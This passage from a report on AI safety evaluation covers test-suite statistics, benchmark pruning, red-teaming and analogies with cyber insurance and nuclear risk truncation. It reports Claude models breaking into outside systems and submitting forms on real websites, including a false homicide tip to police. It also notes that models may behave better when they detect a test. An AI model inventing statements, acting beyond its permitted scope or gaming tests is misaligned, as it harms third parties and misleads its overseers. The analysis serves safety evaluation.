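These figures treat the suite as a single list. If the suite covers several failure types, what it loses depends on which prompts the evaluator removes. Suppose 520 prompts cover 26 types, with 20 prompts each, and the model passes them all. The evaluator could cut every type to four prompts, or keep all 20 prompts for five types and drop the other 21 types.

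| Version of the suite | Prompts | Upper bound for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Full suite | 520 | 14% |
| Every type thinned to four prompts | 104 | 53% |
| Five types kept whole | 100 | 14% for five types, 100% for the other 21 |

Even the full suite provides rather little evidence about any one type. Thinning the suite makes that evidence much weaker for every type, while dropping a type removes the evidence about it completely. When n is zero, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the evaluator knows no more about that type than before the test.

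Aggregating rare types can hide how weak the evidence is for each one. Suppose an evaluator merges 50 rare types with two prompts each, and none of the 100 prompts produces a failure. The upper bound on the pooled harm rate is about 3 percent. For any single type, the evidence is still only two clean answers, so the upper bound is 78 percent.

Both bounds are correct, but the pooled bound applies to the average harm rate across all 50 types, while the other applies to each type separately. If one type fails half the time and the others never fail, the average harm rate is 1 percent, well within the pooled bound. The merged category would still have a 25 percent chance of a clean result. To bring the bound for each type down to 3 percent, the evaluator would need about 100 prompts per type, or 5,000 in all. The pooled figure is a fair guide to a single type only if the evaluator has some reason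 to think the types fail together, for example because they share a cause.

### Similar prompts count for less

All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent, and in real suites they often aren't. Benchmark designers write many prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will tend to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

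1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model for reported results.

The correction makes some kinds of pruning look better. Thinning each family from 25 prompts to 5 leaves 104 prompts, which are worth about 74 independent ones. That removes 80 percent of the prompts but loses only about half of the information. If the evaluator instead drops whole families until about 104 prompts remain, those are worth about 31 independent ones. Thinning every family is better here, and it is the opposite of keeping a head and discarding a tail.

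Sampling thousands of answers to one prompt measures that prompt's failure probability well, but it doesn't increase the number of prompts tested. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts that produced a response worse than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. The share of the 1,640 answers that were harmful can't be worked out from this result, because Anthropic counted prompts, not answers.

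### The case for dropping the rarest types

Kaur's results can also support pruning. Suppose no evaluator can run more than 100,000 prompts for one type of harm. With τ and r at 0.5, the lowest certifiable rate is then about 1.4 in 100,000. If the true rate is lower, no fixed set of prompts within that limit can produce a useful clean result, and Kaur thinks evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, since the real rates are mostly unmeasured.

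Keeping a handful of prompts for a very rare harm proves almost nothing. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 tries, five prompts, each run once, have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of revealing it. Repeated clean results on those five prompts could even do damage if a safety report presents them as evidence that the risk is under control.

The effort might do more good in targeted red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to make the model fail. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the harm rate were 0.1 percent, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same. Kaur invented these success rates as an illustration, and they may be optimistic.

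The gap between the campaign's success rates against unsafe and safe models matters more than its success rate against unsafe models alone. If the campaign also succeeds against 85 percent of safe models, one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.5. To measure the rate for unsafe models, the red team needs a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. The estimate will be too high if the real target behaves better when it detects a test.

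Another option is to search records of what models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which a Claude model had broken into real outside systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three, because it overlooked a set in which the model had internet access. Such a search can cover far more behaviour than any suite, but it can miss incidents if the people running it don't know which transcripts to check.

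Evaluators can also count a more common warning sign. A stricter scoring rule that flags borderline answers raises the measured harm rate, which can make it high enough for an ordinary suite to detect. For example, an agent might leak a customer's data once in 10,000 tasks but open the wrong customer's file once in 100. Halving the odds takes 138 clean tasks for the wrong file and almost 14,000 for the leak. Counting the more common problem works only if the rates of the two problems rise and fall together.

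### Why a few prompts may still be worth keeping

The argument for dropping rare types is right about clean results, but a model can also fail on a retained prompt. Kaur mainly compares a harm rate with half that rate, and in that comparison one failure can at most double the odds of danger. Evaluators usually consider a wider range of rates. Suppose they believe a failure occurs once in 100,000 tries but worry that a new model might fail once in 10. At least one failure in five prompts is about 8,000 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

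A failure rate could plausibly rise from 1 in 100,000 to 30 percent after developers retrain a model or give it new tools. If it does, five prompts have an 83 percent chance of producing at least one failure. Five prompts can't show that the rate has stayed at 1 in 100,000, and anyone who reports their results should say so. But five short prompts cost very little, and dropping them is unlikely to save enough to fund a red-team campaign. It is harder to decide whether to keep agent tasks that cost several dollars each.

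One failure can also show that a model is able to do something. If the procedure for confirming a harmful output is wrong 1 percent of the time, a confirmed case multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100. A clean result hardly changes those odds, because a model that has the ability but very rarely uses it will usually not use it in a test. Kaur warns against comparing the 100 with the 0.77 for a clean AdvBench run, because the 100 is about whether the model can fail and the 0.77 is about how often it does.

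We can learn a lot from a single failure, such as the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour by Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. On July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Haiku was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form.

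The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page had no description of the killer. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying they "did not rule out form submissions." The website marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

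This one case showed that the model could invent a witness statement and send it to the police, and that its instructions had a gap. Nobody needed to know the failure rate to act on either fact. In response to this and the other incidents, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. The false tip would be easy to lose in a ranking by frequency or in a merged category, as would the lone crash report that led Microsoft to a serious Windows flaw.

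The incident is weaker support for keeping old test prompts. Anthropic wasn't testing for false police tips, and the failure appeared while the model was inventing its own tasks, not on a fixed set of prompts. But now that evaluators know about it, they can put a copy of such a form in a simulated website and test every new model on it. Someone also has to read the results. The police learned of the July tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay "unacceptable."

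### From a test score to the risk in use

A bound on the harm rate in a test does not by itself bound harm in use. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79 percent rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for them. The review recommends combining failure rates with estimates of how often people make each kind of request. When these estimates are included, systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in estimated risk.

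Two types of failure can have equally clean test results but pose different risks. Suppose a model passes 520 prompts for each type, so the upper bound on both failure rates is 0.57 percent. If users make the first kind of request once in 1,000 conversations and the second once in 10,000, a billion conversations could include up to about 5,700 failures of the first type and 570 of the second. If each failure of the second type does 100 times as much harm, the upper bound on total harm is ten times as high for the second type.

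This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble what users actually ask. Without some link between the two, a clean result puts no limit on the harm rate outside the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

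The review suggests treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the real risk and adding a safety margin, as engineers do when they build a bridge to carry more than its expected load. But a clean result has an observed failure rate of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by a safety factor. Applying the factor to the upper bound would make more sense. With a tenfold margin, a clean result on 520 prompts would allow for a harm rate of 5.7 percent, and one on 104 prompts would allow for 28 percent.

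## How cyber insurers and nuclear risk analysts treat rare, costly events

Cyber insurers and nuclear risk analysts also have to judge the risk of events too rare to appear in their records. Cyber insurers use small past losses to estimate how often a huge one would occur. Nuclear analysts model what could go wrong in a plant, then calculate how often each accident would happen, including accidents nobody has ever seen. Both leave out some rare events, but nuclear analysts check how much risk they have left out.

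### Small cyber incidents as a guide to catastrophes

A cyber catastrophe is an incident that causes losses at many organisations at once. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to estimate how often the worst ones would happen. Their initial list had 24 catastrophes in 30 years, only 6 of them in the last decade, which they say is too few to test whether the losses follow a power law. They therefore studied "cyber kittens", which also hit at least two organisations but cost less than $1 billion, and assumed that small and large events follow the same distribution.

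Researchers had an AI model read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identify those that came from a shared event. It found more than 150 events, with over 5,000 claims. When the researchers checked 600 claims by hand, they found 4 errors.

Claims don't show the full cost of an event, because a policy pays nothing below its deductible and nothing above its limit. Henderson and colleagues instead measured an event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for years with fewer claims. The period's four known catastrophes were all among the ten largest events by this measure. The most expensive of them, the CrowdStrike outage, cost about $1.7 billion and ranked third.

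The fitted density exponent was 1.74, so the tail exponent α is 0.74, and an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. Henderson and colleagues tested the fit by generating artificial datasets from the fitted power law. Of these, 52 percent fit a power law worse than the real data did; a share under 10 percent would have counted against the power law. A lognormal and a power law with its largest values cut back both fit slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. They kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

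They estimate that an event the size of the MOVEit data breach, the largest by number of victims, should happen about every 4 years. One 10 times as large should happen every 28 years, and one 100 times as large every 206 years. They expect the largest of these to cost $100 billion to $250 billion. If MOVEit cost $2 billion, as they assume in one calculation, a $100 billion loss is only 50 times as large. Interpolating between their figures gives about one loss of that size every 110 years.

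These figures are very uncertain. The 206-year figure is an average over 10,000 resampled versions of the data, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Averaging the waiting times also makes the event look rarer than averaging its frequencies would. If one version of the data implies a catastrophe every 50 years and another implies one every 1,000 years, the average wait is 525 years, but the average frequency is about once every 95 years.

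The historical record is ambiguous too. If MOVEit cost $1 billion, there have been nine events at least ten times as costly since 1998, whereas the estimate implies about one. Henderson and colleagues reply that most of the losses on the historical list date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as CrowdStrike. Leaving out the early years is reasonable if they are no longer a good guide, but it leaves very few events to check the estimate against.

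### Most of the expected loss may not be on the record

Dividing past losses by size would keep MOVEit and other costly events, but it would miss any loss that hasn't happened yet. If an event 100 times the size of MOVEit occurs once in 206 years, a five-year record has about a 2 percent chance of containing one.

The missing events could matter more than the recorded ones. Suppose losses are proportional to the number of victims, α is 0.74, and no event can be more than 1,000 times as large as MOVEit. The expected loss from events at least as large as MOVEit would then break down as follows.

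| Size compared with MOVEit | Share of expected loss | Any in 2020–2024? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 times | 16% | Yes |
| 10 to 100 times | 30% | No |
| 100 to 1,000 times | 54% | No |

An insurer who kept every event on the five-year list would still have no example of the events that account for 84 percent of this expected loss.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that losses rise in proportion to victims. If losses grew as the number of victims to the power of 0.7, α for losses would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, and the mean would be finite. Henderson and colleagues give some reasons to expect slower growth. Research on data breaches has found that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger, and during the NotPetya attack, companies that heard about it shut down their computers before it reached them. The pure power law may therefore be too pessimistic.

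### Cryptocurrency losses that fail the power-law test

Cryptocurrency provides a larger loss record. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) examined 601 hacks and other technical exploits from 2016 to 2026 that emergency controls, such as pausing a trading system, might have contained. Fewer than 50 of these incidents accounted for about 80 percent of the $9.6 billion in total losses.

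Elem and Talmon say that a p-value below 0.001 confirms a power law, but in this kind of test a low p-value is evidence against one, because chance would very rarely produce such a poor fit if the losses did follow the power law. The largest gap between their fitted curve and the data was 15 percentage points. If they fitted all 601 losses, chance would produce a gap of more than about 6 points less than one time in 20.

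The reported exponent, about 1.33, doesn't match the concentration of losses either. If it is the tail exponent, the 50 largest of the 601 losses should hold about 54 percent of the total. If it is the exponent of the density curve, the tail exponent is only 0.33 and those 50 losses should hold almost all of the total. Under a lognormal distribution with σ of about 2.2, they would hold 80 percent. The losses are still extremely concentrated, but these results are a poor basis for predicting how large the next loss could be.

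Elem and Talmon also excluded ten collapses, including those of the exchange FTX and the currency Terra, because no emergency pause could have prevented them. That makes sense for a study of emergency pauses, but those ten cost $61.8 billion, or 78 percent of the losses in the full list of 705 incidents. The average loss is $16 million for the 601 exploits and $112 million for the full list, so a $50 million theft would be in the head of the exploit list but in the tail of the full list.

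### AI losses could become heavy-tailed

Insurers don't yet have a comparable shared record of losses from AI agents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend building one and warn of "signs of thickening tails". The worst incidents appear to be getting worse, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. More than 80 percent of deployments rely on three providers of AI models, so a single defect could cause losses at many companies at once. AI losses could become heavy-tailed if these trends continue, but neither shows that they already are.

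*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes one way that damage from AI could follow a power law. In its simple mathematical model, an AI system does no damage until some quantity, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it, crosses a threshold and the system jumps to a harmful state. If damage grows without limit as the quantity gets closer to the threshold from above, random variation in the quantity produces power-law damage. The model is not based on data, and other assumptions about the jump can give a lighter upper tail.

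Past losses would be a weak guide even if insurers had them. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, an eightfold increase in a year, so a five-year record would mostly describe much less capable systems. They want insurers to set prices using performance evaluations. If a developer has pruned the rare cases from an evaluation suite, the insurer may underprice the same risks that are missing from the loss record.

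Insurers can also limit their exposure by excluding some losses from a policy. Trout and colleagues advise them to exclude losses they can't currently insure, such as those at many customers caused by a failure at one model provider. An exclusion protects the insurer by leaving the loss with somebody else. Dropping a test doesn't protect an AI developer in this way, because the developer and its users still bear the harm if the failure it tested for occurs.

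### Expected shortfall and stress scenarios

Risk managers also use expected shortfall to account for rare, large losses. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1 percent of years, whereas value at risk is only the threshold where those cases begin.

For example, suppose a company could face any of 1,000 equally likely years:

| Number of years | Loss in each |
|---|---|
| 950 | None |
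| 40 | $1 million |
| 9 | $10 million |
| 1 | $1 billion |

The average loss is $1.13 million. The worst 1 percent is the last ten years in the table, so the value at risk is $10 million. The expected shortfall is $109 million because it includes the billion-dollar year. If that year cost $1 trillion instead, the value at risk would stay the same, but the expected shortfall would rise to about $100 billion.

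But estimating expected shortfall still requires knowing about the worst year. A company with 50 years of records has a 95 percent chance of never having had such a year, so it would probably estimate its expected shortfall at $10 million or less.

Fitting a distribution can extend the estimate beyond the record, but the answer then depends on the fit. For a power law, expected shortfall is the value at risk multiplied by

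α/(α−1).

Expected shortfall is twice the value at risk when α is 2, 11 times as large when α is 1.1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. If losses are proportional to the number of victims, expected shortfall would be infinite under the power law that Henderson and colleagues fitted to cyber incidents, but finite under the lognormal that fits about equally well. The shape of an upper tail can be hard to estimate even with thousands of results, as it was for toxicity scores.

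*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, sensibly limits expected shortfall to cases where evaluators have "a defensible loss distribution". Otherwise, they should report stress scenarios instead of inventing a figure. Cyber losses probably don't meet this condition, and losses from AI agents are even further from meeting it.

A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event and lists the assumptions behind it. The evaluator asks whether the system and the organisation could withstand the loss, without having to estimate how likely the event is. R-BED requires at least one scenario for every possible consequence that is severe or irreversible, and for any system with authority to act at scale. If nobody has assessed the scenario, the claim that the organisation could withstand the loss remains unresolved, even if the expected loss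 is low. R-BED doesn't allow full deployment while a claim tied to a severe or irreversible consequence is unresolved.

A pruned suite would keep the tests needed for a stress scenario, regardless of how often the failures they check for have occurred. For example, a company whose AI agent issues refunds might imagine a faulty update that makes the agent overpay thousands of customers in an hour. The company would keep the tests for oversized refunds, repeated refunds and a broken spending limit, even if it had never seen any of these failures.

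Srivastava also explains how safeguards can make a serious failure look unimportant. Expected loss is the chance of a failure, multiplied by the chance that it gets past the safeguards and does harm, multiplied by the average harm. Suppose the refund agent attempts a wrongful $5,000 refund once in 1,000 sessions, and a separate software check misses one attempt in 1,000. The expected loss is half a cent per session. If somebody disables the check, the expected loss rises to $5. An evaluator who divides failure types by expected harm might drop the test for wrongful refunds only because the check currently works. R-BED avoids this by classifying consequences as if the safeguards didn't exist.

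Stress scenarios are limited by what people think to include and how well they estimate the damage. Henderson and colleagues note that earlier studies of extreme cyberattacks used different methods, and their damage estimates ranged from 0.2 to 2 percent of gross domestic product. R-BED is a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether it leads to better decisions.

### Dropping accidents from a nuclear risk model

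Nuclear analysts can calculate the risk of accidents that have never happened because they know roughly how often the parts of a plant fail. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, starts with events that could set off an accident, such as a relief valve that sticks open. Analysts then work out which further failures would damage the reactor core.

Suppose a valve sticks open once in ten years, and each of two backup systems fails once in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, all three will coincide about once in 10 million years. Analysts call this combination a minimal cut set if all three failures together would damage the core but any two would not. Adding up the frequencies of all the minimal cut sets gives roughly the core damage frequency. Real assessments also have to include shared causes, such as a software error that disables both backups at once.

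A large plant model can have an enormous number of cut sets. In *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees*, Modarres and Dezfuli (1984) described leaving some of them out as the usual practice. In this practice, called truncation, analysts choose a frequency limit and drop every cut set below it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) advises analysts in Regulatory Guide 1.200 to set the limit low enough that the core damage frequency is "stable with respect to further reduction in the truncation value". They can lower the limit step by step, add the cut sets that this brings back, and stop when the total no longer changes much. The guide gives no percentage threshold for this change.

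An older guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives a rule of thumb of setting the limit at a thousandth of the total core damage frequency, so that analysts drop only cut sets that each contribute less than that. According to the guide, only a sensitivity study, in which analysts lower the limit and recalculate, can show that the limit is low enough. The IAEA has since replaced the guide with *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2016).

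An assessment of the ESBWR, a boiling-water reactor design, shows why the rule of thumb isn't enough. *Core Damage Frequency Quantification* estimates the design's core damage frequency from internal events at full power as 1.22 × 10⁻⁸ per year. The rule of thumb would set the limit at a thousandth of that, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and at most 103 cut sets are that frequent. The 200 most frequent cut sets account for only 54 percent of the total, so the rule of thumb would drop more than 45 percent of the risk.

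The analysts used a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year and kept 173,798 cut sets. The table shows how many they would have kept at higher limits. The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the cut sets added at each later step are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

| Frequency limit (per year) | Cut sets kept | Share of the final total added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 1,131 | About 76% |
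| 10⁻¹³ | 3,028 | About 6% |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 45,518 | About 14% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 173,798 | About 4% |

A small change at one step therefore doesn't show that the total has settled. Lowering the limit from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹³ adds about 6 percent to the total, but the next step adds more than twice as much because it brings in over 42,000 cut sets. The total settles only if the number of new cut sets keeps growing less than tenfold each time the limit falls tenfold. That number less than doubles at 10⁻¹³, rises about 22-fold at 10⁻¹⁴, and roughly triples at 10⁻¹⁵.

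Some models don't need truncation. A speaker in NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* describes how an engineer exactly solved a very large model of the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland. The method stores the combinations of failures, called cut sets, in a compact diagram instead of listing them. The speaker's small example used 37,000 points to represent a billion cut sets.

### The same list under the head/tail rule

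The ESBWR cut sets are highly concentrated, so they look well suited to the head/tail rule. Their average frequency is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per year. Under the same rough assumption as in the table, about 9,600 cut sets are above the average. They make up 5.5 percent of the list and account for about 87 percent of the risk.

This is a large reduction, but it leaves out about 13 percent of the risk, and the rule doesn't require anyone to calculate that share. Dividing the head again would leave about 1,100 cut sets with about three-quarters of the risk. Both heads easily meet the 40 percent condition, which limits only the number of items in the head.

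An evaluator could add such a check by calculating the tail's share of the total and refusing to drop the tail if that share is too large. This works for the reactor because the analysts have already estimated the frequencies of the small cut sets. If they had listed only accidents that had occurred, they would have had almost nothing to add up.

Ranking by frequency also makes more sense here than in a general safety suite, because every cut set leads to core damage. Analysts calculate a separate total, the large early release frequency, for worse accidents, which release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

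A separate total for each group is important because a check on the overall total can miss a small but dangerous group. In the ESBWR assessment, accidents in which radioactive material already has a path around the containment account for only 1.2 percent of the core damage frequency, so dropping them all would barely change the total. For an analysis of one group of accidents, IAEA's older guide recommends checking that group's own contribution instead. A safety evaluator could likewise check each severity class separately, so that many minor failures don't hide the loss of a few catastrophic ones.

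### What a safety suite would need to copy the check

To check the discarded total in the same way, an AI evaluator would need a list of the ways the system can fail, including ones nobody has seen, with a probability for each. Nuclear analysts can build such a list because they have failure rates for valves, pumps and operators. Nobody has broken down a language model into parts whose failure rates combine to predict a harmful answer.

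Counts of observed failures are a poor substitute. In Koopman's fleet with 100,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each kind that never came up in testing has an observed count of zero. Including those kinds would leave the total unchanged, so it would appear stable even though they would cause nearly all future surprises.

Evaluators can build a partial model for an AI agent whose actions are checked by separate safeguards. For example, a fraudulent payment might go through only if the agent attempts it, a software check misses it and a human reviewer approves it. Evaluators can test the software check and the reviewer by submitting fraudulent payments themselves, even if the agent has never attempted one.

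Suppose the software misses 10 percent of these payments and the reviewer misses 20 percent. If their mistakes are independent, 2 percent will get past both. But if the same forged invoices fool both, the figure could be as high as 10 percent. Srivastava recommends using the full range, from 0 to 10 percent, unless somebody has shown that the safeguards fail independently. The evaluator would still need to estimate how often the agent attempts such payments, which is the hardest number to know in advance.

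The evaluator would also have to repeat the calculation after changing the system. Nuclear analysts sometimes measure a component's importance by assuming it is certain to fail and calculating how much the total risk rises. The IAEA's older guide warns that a component missing from a truncated list will seem to have no effect, so analysts should solve the whole model again. Similarly, a failure type that evaluators dropped because it was rare could seem harmless, even if it would do enormous damage once a new version of the AI system made it common.

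Even a nuclear model leaves out some risks entirely, and lowering the frequency limit doesn't add them. Under NRC guidance on uncertainty, regulators need to consider these omissions when analysts simplify a model or screen out some hazards. Regulatory Guide 1.200, for instance, excludes sabotage from the human failures that analysts have to model. An AI safety suite could hardly exclude deliberate misuse, but the probability of misuse is especially hard to estimate because attackers change their methods when safeguards change.
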